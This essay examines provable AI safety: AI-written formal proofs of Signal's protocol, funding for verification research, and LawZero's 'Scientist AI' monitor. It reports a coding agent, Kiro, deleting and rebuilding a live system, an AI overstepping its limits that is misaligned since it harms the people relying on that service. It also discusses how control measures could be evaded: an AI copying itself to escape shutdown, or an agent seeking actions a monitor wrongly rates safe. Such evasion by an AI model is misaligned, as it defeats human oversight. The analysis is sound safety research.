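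In a simplified version, the app computes each new key from the old one with a function *H* that is easy to calculate but very hard to reverse:

*k₁₁* = *H*(*k₁₀*)

A thief who steals *k₁₀* can calculate *k₁₁* but can't work back to *k₉*, so earlier messages stay private. To protect later ones, the two phones agree on a fresh secret *r* and include it in the next calculation:

*k₁₂* = *H*(*k₁₁*, *r*)

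The thief knows *k₁₁* but not *r*, and is locked out again. This doesn't help if the thief still has access to the phone and can steal *r* too. It also relies on *H* being hard to reverse, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved for any function of this kind. Verifying a messenger therefore proves that nobody can break the protection without disproving a mathematical assumption.

Signal used formal verification before Tegmark's foundation got involved. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (2025) describes how the verification company helped Signal's engineers write models of SPQR, a new protocol meant to resist quantum computers. According to iTnews' *Comms app Signal adds quantum-proof encryption protocol layer*, Signal repeated its formal checks whenever a developer changed the code. These earlier proofs covered the design and smaller parts of the code.

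### Google DeepMind gets there first

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a far more complete result. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) reported that AI agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. The work took four weeks. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), they called it the first verification of a widely deployed protocol's implementation "by any method". If they are right, Signal Shot had not yet reached that goal.

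The proof covers the compiled version of libsignal, the library that contains Signal's protocol, for a common type of processor, so the compiler can't introduce an error that the proof misses. Human experts reviewed every specification. The agents wrote the proofs and flagged about 1% of the code for people to check. Kohli and Chaudhuri reported over three million lines of proof. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reported 1.2 million lines about the protocol and 5.3 million about the machine instructions. It isn't clear why the totals differ, but either is far more than a person could read.

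DeepMind's researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the agents proved that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is more informative than a failure to prove the code safe, which could also happen with secure code. The researchers found no new flaws in the parts they examined.

According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the result depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the security goals and the behaviour of the machine. People still have to trust these lines as well as the proof checker, the only part whose length Tegmark mentioned in his 2025 talk. Running Lean cannot confirm that the lines describe the right goals or the right machine.

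The proof also assumes that low-level cryptographic operations behave as described. The Beneficial AI Foundation's work on curve25519-dalek could help justify that assumption, provided that its specifications match the descriptions used in the proof. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), which received DARPA support, cites the foundation's project as an independent verification of the same library. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes similar work on the company's own cryptographic code, using Rust, Aeneas, Lean and AI agents. Several well-funded organisations therefore had reasons to pursue this research that were unrelated to controlling AGI.

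DeepMind ran its study as a research project at no cost to Signal, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. Tegmark's April slides list an engineer from Google's Chrome team among Signal Shot's collaborators, so the two companies' researchers and the foundation had at least some contact, though this doesn't show that the foundation prompted DeepMind's study. Signal's earlier verification work made the study faster, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

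The proof covers much less than the app people use, although Tom's Hardware took it to mean that "Signal is safe". It doesn't cover the rest of the mobile app, the phone's operating system or Signal's builds for other types of device. It also doesn't protect against someone reading a message over the recipient's shoulder, or a sender adding the wrong person to a group. The protocol's own protection against quantum computers is limited too, because confirming two people's identities when they first connect still depends on an older kind of cryptography. Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before DeepMind could produce proofs like this for all software.

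### Does knowledge become easier to extract?

Tegmark's case for using this kind of work on superintelligence depends on a conjecture that more intelligent systems can turn a larger fraction of their knowledge into code. In the November 2025 talk, he said that cats can't code and that people can turn a modest fraction of their knowledge into code. He expects a system close to superintelligence to be "very good" at exporting what it knows as provably safe programs, which people could then use without ever deploying the network. As an example, he said that if Yoshua Bengio invented a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write it down and verify it rather than put him at the controls.

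The recent results support only part of this. AI has clearly become better at writing verified code, but the conjecture is about the fraction of a network's skills that can be exported, and nobody in these projects measured how much the models knew in total. Suppose one network has 100 skills and can export 20, while its successor has 1,000 and can export 100. The successor exports five times as many skills, but the fraction falls from 20% to 10%. People could use the other 900 skills only by deploying the network, compared with 80 before, so they would be more tempted to deploy it.

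Flying a rocket is a favourable example because engineers can specify where it should go and how much fuel it may use. A good translator or doctor relies partly on judgement that is hard to put into rules. A more intelligent system might be better at explaining such judgement, but it might also develop more judgement that is hard to explain. Even if a system could export its skill as a program, someone would still need to specify what counts as a good translation.

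MIPS can't settle the question either, because Tegmark's conjecture is about networks that describe their own knowledge. MIPS extracts knowledge from outside, from networks that can't explain themselves, and it works best on small ones. A better test would take several models of increasing ability, choose skills they currently perform without writing programs, have each model write code to do the same tasks, and measure how much of the model's performance the code retains. If that share rose steadily with model ability across many kinds of skill, the conjecture would look much stronger.

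### Code, its surroundings and the AI itself

Projects in this field can aim to prove things about the code an AI writes, the software around an AI, or the AI's own behaviour. Success with one doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

The evidence is strongest for code that an AI writes. The vericoding tests show that AI can often write small programs with proofs, and the zlib and Signal results show that AI can prove important properties of real software. So far, these results support Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI would do this work. People still write or review the specifications, and Tan's experiments suggest that this human work becomes more important as AI gets better at passing the checks.

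The same methods should help with software around an AI, such as the programs that isolate it from the internet or decide which files it may open. Like the code in the Signal project, this software has to enforce fairly precise rules against an attacker. According to Tan, Amazon has already verified Cedar, a language for writing such permissions. Its engineers used a specification in Lean and then tested the working Rust program against it, so the program could still differ from the specification in ways the tests missed. DeepMind's work on compiled code suggests that AI could close such gaps. But none of these projects verified a complete system for containing a powerful AI, which would include hardware and people as well as software.

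There is almost no evidence that proofs about an AI's own behaviour are feasible. MIPS came closest, but its proof was about a short Python program for adding numbers, not the neural network the program came from. DeepMind proved nothing about Gemini, the AI that wrote the proofs for Signal. It didn't need to for this job, because the checker verified the proofs. But the result doesn't show what Gemini would do with access to a bank account or a laboratory, and a proof about that would also need a world model.

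Tan describes an accident at Amazon. In late 2025 the company gave its coding agent, Kiro, access to a live system, and the agent chose to fix a routine problem by deleting the system and rebuilding it. One of Amazon's services was unavailable for 13 hours. If Kiro had permission to delete the system, even a perfectly verified permission checker would have allowed the deletion.

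## 2025–2026: Public campaigns, new grants and the place of proof in them

Software can enforce limits on an AI, but people have to choose the limits and decide whether to build the AI at all. In 2025 and 2026, FLI concentrated on whether to build it. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would be lifted only with scientific agreement and public support, and it didn't make a proof one of the conditions.

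### A ban that consensus can lift

FLI set these conditions in its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Earlier that year, Aguirre had argued in his essay *Keep the Future Human* that people should keep AGI and superintelligence off limits and build more limited AI tools instead. In *Control Inversion* he warned that superintelligent agents would take power from the people who built them. A reader can accept both arguments without believing that proof is the only remedy.

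The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of a three-day meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. Its supporters include faith groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners, according to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. They agreed with "the spirit" of 33 principles, none of which mentions proof or formal verification. The declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in.

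Under these conditions, a proof is neither necessary nor sufficient for lifting the ban. Suppose researchers publish a machine-checked Lean proof that a planned superintelligence will never disable its off switch. The ban would stay in place if most scientists doubted the proof's model of the world, or if the public still opposed the project. Scientists might also reach a consensus without a proof, based on theory and years of experience with weaker systems.

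Tegmark and Omohundro had reason to reject that second route because an adversary could fake the evidence. Scientists who rely on the same misleading tests can all agree and still be wrong. On this point, the declaration sets a weaker standard than the 2023 paper did.

The declaration might still lead to a demand for proof. The ban covers development, so scientists would have to reach their consensus before anyone had a superintelligence to test. Engineers can prove things about a design before they build it, so proof is one of the few kinds of evidence that could be available in time. Someone who believes the only-path claim could therefore sign the declaration and expect the scientists to insist on proof eventually.

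The only-path claim also gives a direct argument for a ban:

1. Only proof can make AGI controllable.
2. Nobody can yet prove that an AGI is safe.
3. Nobody should build an AGI that people can't control.
4. Therefore, nobody should build AGI yet.

FLI's public case doesn't need the first two steps. FLI only has to show that scientists disagree about whether people can control superintelligence, which they plainly do. This is much easier to defend than a claim about every possible method of control. It also lets FLI work with people who reject the first step, such as Nate Soares, whose book's website says that a safety proof is probably impossible.

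The declaration's ban is also narrower than the argument above, because it applies only to superintelligence, not to AGI in general. For highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious", the declaration calls for a review before development and for independent overseers who can prohibit or override the system. A reviewer could accept a proof as evidence but wouldn't have to require one.

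### Which principles could anyone prove?

A few of the declaration's principles would make reasonable specifications. One says that operators must be able to shut down a powerful AI "promptly". An engineer might take this to mean two seconds and write:

*stop*(*t*) ⇒ the system sends no command at any time after *t* + 2

This says that if an operator presses the switch at time *t*, the AI goes silent within two seconds and stays silent. It should be feasible to prove this for a simple device that cuts the AI's network connection. But an AI that sends 1,000 commands a second could send another 2,000 before the connection closes. If it has already copied itself to another computer, the proof doesn't cover the copy, which can keep running.

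Another principle of the declaration rules out AI designed to replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It treats such designs as too dangerous in themselves, so it would forbid autonomous self-improvement even if every new version came with a valid safety proof. FLI had funded research on that kind of proof through Ramana Kumar's 2015 grant.

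Most of the other principles have no obvious formal version. The declaration says that AI shouldn't stunt children's social growth, supplant family and friendship, or enfeeble its users. Nobody could check these principles with Lean, and the declaration doesn't propose it. It calls for chatbots to be tested "like drugs", with trials for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Tegmark had made the same comparison for AGI in 2023.

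| Position | What someone has to show | Is proof required? | Would proof be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper | That an AGI meets its safety requirements | Yes | Yes, if its assumptions are true |
| Tegmark's December 2023 talk | At least a quantitative limit on harm | Preferred | Yes |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, on superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public buy-in | No | No |
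| Pro-Human AI Declaration, on highly autonomous AI | Whatever independent reviewers demand | No | Up to the reviewers |

The coalition published a poll alongside *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. It found that 69% of respondents agreed with banning superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety, 9% disagreed and 22% did neither. The condition was consensus, so the result doesn't show how many people would want or trust a proof. The pollsters also asked respondents to choose between two descriptions of AI policy, one about human control and accountability and the other about speed and minimal regulation. People who favour fast development with strict safety rules may have found that choice difficult.

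### Pressure on the companies

FLI also publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices. Grades are useful only if safety comes in degrees. If proof were the only standard, every company developing AGI would get the same failing grade.

In June 2026 Anthropic warned about AI that improves itself and urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded in its *Statement* (2026) by recalling its 2023 letter, which had asked for a pause and, FLI noted, "was not heeded". Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, published six months after that letter, would have offered a different lesson, that a pause helps only if people use the time to develop proofs.

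Tegmark, Aguirre and Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", has quietly weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. The signatories conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They do not propose a test of whether a company is safe, or ask for a proof or a ban.

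The statement doesn't appear to have been an FLI project. The contact addresses on its website belong to the Center for AI Safety, which announced its own signature in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). FLI and Tallinn have both funded that organisation, but neither is known to have paid for the statement.

At least 80 people signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They include three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. George Hotz and Guillaume Verdon, who want AI to advance quickly, signed alongside the leaders of PauseAI, who want to stop it. People with such different views could agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved, but they would be unlikely to agree on what would make AGI safe.

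The day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, Tegmark told The National that the company's leaders were inconsistent. He said they warn in public of "uncontrollable systems that could cause human extinction within a decade" but race ahead in private, and he urged investors to think twice. Three years earlier he had called proof a way to control such systems, but a short warning to investors left little room to discuss a research programme.

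### What FLI's grants paid for

FLI's grants rose from about $7.3 million in 2024 to $26.7 million in 2025, when its total spending was $46.2 million. If that total includes the grants, as total expenses normally do, about $19.5 million went to everything else, such as salaries, policy work and campaigns. The totals don't separate technical research from other subjects.

The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* gives a better idea of its priorities. It describes eight grants to institutions:

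- **Media and culture:** a journalism project called *Unmasking AI*, film and video work by HITRECORD, and a programme at the Foresight Institute to promote hopeful visions of the future.
- **Religion and family:** Organized Intelligence, a faith-informed initiative in Utah, and a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI".
- **Policy and research:** the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy, and CARMA, which does research on the risks of advanced AI and campaigns on the results.
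- **A professional community:** the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

None of these is a formal-methods project. But FLI presents the list as a selection and says it made many of its other 2025 grants through separate calls for proposals. Some of those grants may have gone to people working on proofs. The selection does show that FLI was willing to spend on culture and religion, which had almost no place in its 2015 programme.

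Some of the money went to organisations that later supported FLI's campaign. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of more than 40 organisations, including Organized Intelligence and the Institute for Family Studies. The institute almost certainly ran the "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project, since FLI describes the recipient as an institute that studies marriage and family life. Tallinn gave the institute another $295,000 through SFF in 2026. He has also supported other signatories, including the Center for Humane Technology, CivAI and PauseAI.

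These grants may have helped FLI build the coalition, although groups that already agreed with FLI would have been likely to receive them anyway. The big trade unions on the list, such as the American Federation of Teachers, have their own members and income. Either way, the grants helped spread a message about human control and family life that did not include proof.

### A mission that promises a guarantee

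The IASEAI grant is the easiest to mistake for support for provable safety. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) gives the amount as $1,950,000 and describes the association's mission as ensuring that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". Counting it as a grant for proofs would roughly double the total linked to provable safety in 2023 and 2024, which is $2 million even on a generous count.

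The grant is for general support, so the association can spend it on anything in its remit, which includes shaping policy, promoting research and building a community. The mission states a goal but no method, and governments could pursue that goal through licences, inspections and liability laws without requiring proofs. A proof would also need a specification of what it means to operate "ethically", and neither FLI nor the association offers one in the description.

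In everyday use, a car maker that "guarantees" an engine for ten years promises to repair it if it fails, but has not proved that it never will. FLI doesn't say in its description whether the association means a promise of this sort or the mathematical guarantee in the 2024 paper.

FLI published the page with the grant amount in July 2026, but it lists a general-support grant to the association with the same description under 2025. The two entries probably refer to the same grant.

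### Tallinn, Moskovitz and formal verification

SFF's donors came closer to funding proofs directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists four recipients in its 2025 and 2026 rounds whose titles or backgrounds suggest formal verification:

| Recipient | Round | Tallinn | Moskovitz | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Payor | 2025 | $202,000 | None | Research led by Payor |
| James Payor | 2026 | $9,000 | $198,000 | "Formal Verification Foundations Research" |
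| Stanford University | 2026 | $35,000, plus up to $40,000 in matching | None | "Lean Verification for Safe AI" |
| Atlas Computing | 2026 | $2,049,000 | $727,000 | General support |
| Oath Technologies | 2026 | $2,732,000 | $243,000 | General support |

The Payor and Stanford grants of 2026 are the only ones whose stated purpose mentions verification of this kind. They total $282,000, about 0.4% of the $63.64 million that SFF expected to distribute in its main round.

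Atlas probably belongs in the count too. It has proposed AI-assisted tools for writing specifications, generating code and proving that the code meets the specifications, which is close to vericoding. Its grant is for general support, so some of the money may go to other work. Counting the whole grant raises the total to $3,058,000, or 4.8% of the round.

Oath is harder to classify because SFF gives no description of its work, and its name could suit a company in almost any branch of computer security. Convergent Research, the charity that receives the money for both Oath and Atlas, also helped to launch the organisation that develops Lean. But it hosts projects in many sciences, including biology, so the connection is only weak evidence that Oath works on proofs. If Oath does, the total would be $6,033,000, or 9.5%.

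The estimate therefore depends mostly on two organisations that received nothing in SFF's 2024 or 2025 rounds. If both work on proofs, SFF's donors gave the subject, in one round, about three times the generous two-year estimate for Tegmark's foundation and MIT group. If neither does, the total for proof in 2026 was less than many of SFF's smaller policy grants.

The money also came from a wider group than before. Tallinn gave most of the larger sum, but Moskovitz funded 96% of Payor's 2026 grant, which is the clearest case of support for formal verification. Moskovitz isn't an FLI director and has no known stake in Tegmark's argument. FLI doesn't appear as a funder in either round.

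#### What Payor works on

Payor's background is in the logic of proofs about proofs, the subject of Ramana Kumar's 2015 grant. A result known as Payor's lemma shows how programs can come to rely on one another. Write □*x* for "*x* has a proof". The lemma says that if a proof system can show

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*

then it can also prove *x*. The argument takes five steps:

1. If *x* is true, then the statement "if *x* has a proof, then *x* is true" is also true. Call this statement *T*.
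2. So if *x* has a proof, *T* has a proof too.
3. By assumption, *x* is true whenever *T* has a proof. Together with step 2, this means that if *x* has a proof, then *x* is true, which is what *T* says.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are therefore a proof of *T*.
5. By the same assumption, *x* is true.

Suppose that *x* means "every program in this group cooperates", and that each program can read the others' code. Each program is written to cooperate if it can prove *T*, the statement that provable cooperation leads to actual cooperation. The lemma then shows that they all cooperate, even though none moves first or assumes that the others will cooperate.

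This might eventually help AI systems check one another, but it is far from a tool for verifying a real program. It assumes that the programs have unlimited time to search for proofs and that each has access to the others' true code. It is unclear from SFF's listing whether Payor's 2026 grant is for this kind of work or something more practical.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Payor received a $210,000 advance before its 2025 round finished. The final recommendation was $202,000, so the assessors added nothing to what he already had. Assessors in two of the three panels supported him, and the rest of the recommended amount came from a formula that averaged all the assessors' views. His grant was about 0.6% of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended that year.

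Stanford's $40,000 in matching money isn't certain either. Under SFF's matching scheme, which began in 2025, the donor matches outside gifts at an agreed rate up to a limit. Stanford would need to raise $40,000 elsewhere to claim the full pledge at a one-to-one rate, but only about $13,300 if Tallinn gives three dollars for each outside dollar. The title of Stanford's project doesn't show whether its proofs would concern AI models, the software around them or AI-written code. Even with the full pledge, the grant would pay for little more than a junior researcher for a year.

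#### The same aims without proofs

SFF's donors gave much more to projects that share some of the 2023 paper's aims but don't depend on proofs. SecureDNA, which checks whether orders for synthetic DNA resemble known hazards, received about $2.3 million across the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA machines to require a safety proof, which would also stop hazards that nobody has listed yet, but SecureDNA's method is available now.

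In 2026 the donors also gave $598,000 to TamperSec for hardware security and $1,174,000 to a project called Trustless TEE. A TEE (trusted execution environment) is a protected part of a chip that keeps its data safe from the rest of the computer. In work on chips, "AI verification", a term used in TamperSec's grant, often means checking that a company or country is keeping to an agreement, for example by not using its chips for a banned training run. An inspector can do this without a mathematical proof.

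Campaigns competed with proof research for the same money. PauseAI Global received $1,497,000 from Tallinn and Moskovitz in 2026, more than five times the Payor and Stanford grants combined. With Atlas added, the total for proof research exceeds PauseAI Global's. Tallinn and Moskovitz therefore showed no clear preference between campaigns and proofs, and they relied on assessors with different views.

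Tallinn had also given $1 million to the Signal Foundation in 2024, before the announcement of the effort by Tegmark's foundation to verify Signal's code. This gift was for general support too. Donors have many other reasons to support Signal, and nothing connects the gift to the later proofs.

### LawZero's different kind of guarantee

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. This was by far the largest commitment to anything resembling guaranteed safety. Bengio co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, but LawZero isn't trying to prove that AI is safe in the sense that Tegmark and Omohundro meant.

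LawZero wants to build "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions about the world and has no goals of its own. It hopes to use this system for research and, as BetaKit put it, as "an AI babysitter for other AIs". A simple version might work as follows:

1. An AI agent proposes an action, such as running a program or ordering a chemical.
2. Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm.
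3. An ordinary program blocks the action if the estimate is above a set limit.

Suppose the limit is one in a million and the agent takes 10,000 actions. If the estimates are right, the chance that any of the actions causes serious harm is at most

10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01

or 1%. This holds even if the risks are related to each other. Nobody has to write a formal definition of harm, because Scientist AI can work from an ordinary description.

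The estimates are also the weak point. If the true risks are up to 100 times higher than Scientist AI predicts, the limit on the total rises to 100% and is useless. An agent trying to cause harm could look for actions that Scientist AI wrongly considers safe. A proof checker doesn't rely on such estimates, so it doesn't have this weakness.

LawZero says it is designing Scientist AI to "reason transparently", which might make bad estimates easier to find. Removing an AI's goals could also make it less likely to mislead people deliberately. Neither measure would prevent an unintentional mistake about an unfamiliar chemical.

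In the announcement from LawZero (2026), Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, called the approach "mathematically grounded" and said it would produce "inherently safe" AI. The first phrase is fair but broad. It also describes an insurer's estimate of how long its customers will live, even though individual customers can die much sooner.

### From private donors to governments

LawZero started with about US$30 million from private donors, including Tallinn and FLI, although that total doesn't show how much either gave. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that LawZero had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025. The extra money included a Gates Foundation grant of undisclosed size for new tests and algorithms. In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing resources, according to LawZero (2026).

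In 2024 Tallinn gave $4 million to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, for a project called "Safe AI for Humanity". LawZero grew out of Mila the next year, and BetaKit used the phrase "safe AI for humanity" to describe what LawZero is trying to create. The money was probably for the same line of research as LawZero's, though SFF's entry doesn't mention LawZero. The gift was four times what Tallinn had given Tegmark's group at MIT.

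So people at the centre of FLI helped pay for an alternative to the 2023 proposal. Tallinn's large gift for a system that estimates probabilities suggests he didn't believe that proof was the only path to controllable AGI. He may support several approaches because he doesn't know which will work.

Canada's share of the new money is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, or more than C$160 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Together, the shares slightly exceed the C$300 million in the headline, probably because of rounding or exchange rates. The words "up to" mean that LawZero might receive less, but even half of the C$300 million would be several times what it had raised from donors by August 2025.

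The governments had their own reasons for paying. The Canadian ministers spoke about national control of AI and good jobs as well as safety. In The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had already said that the country needs its own infrastructure for this research. LawZero plans to spend the money on scientists, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing centre in Canada, which it will set up with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C.
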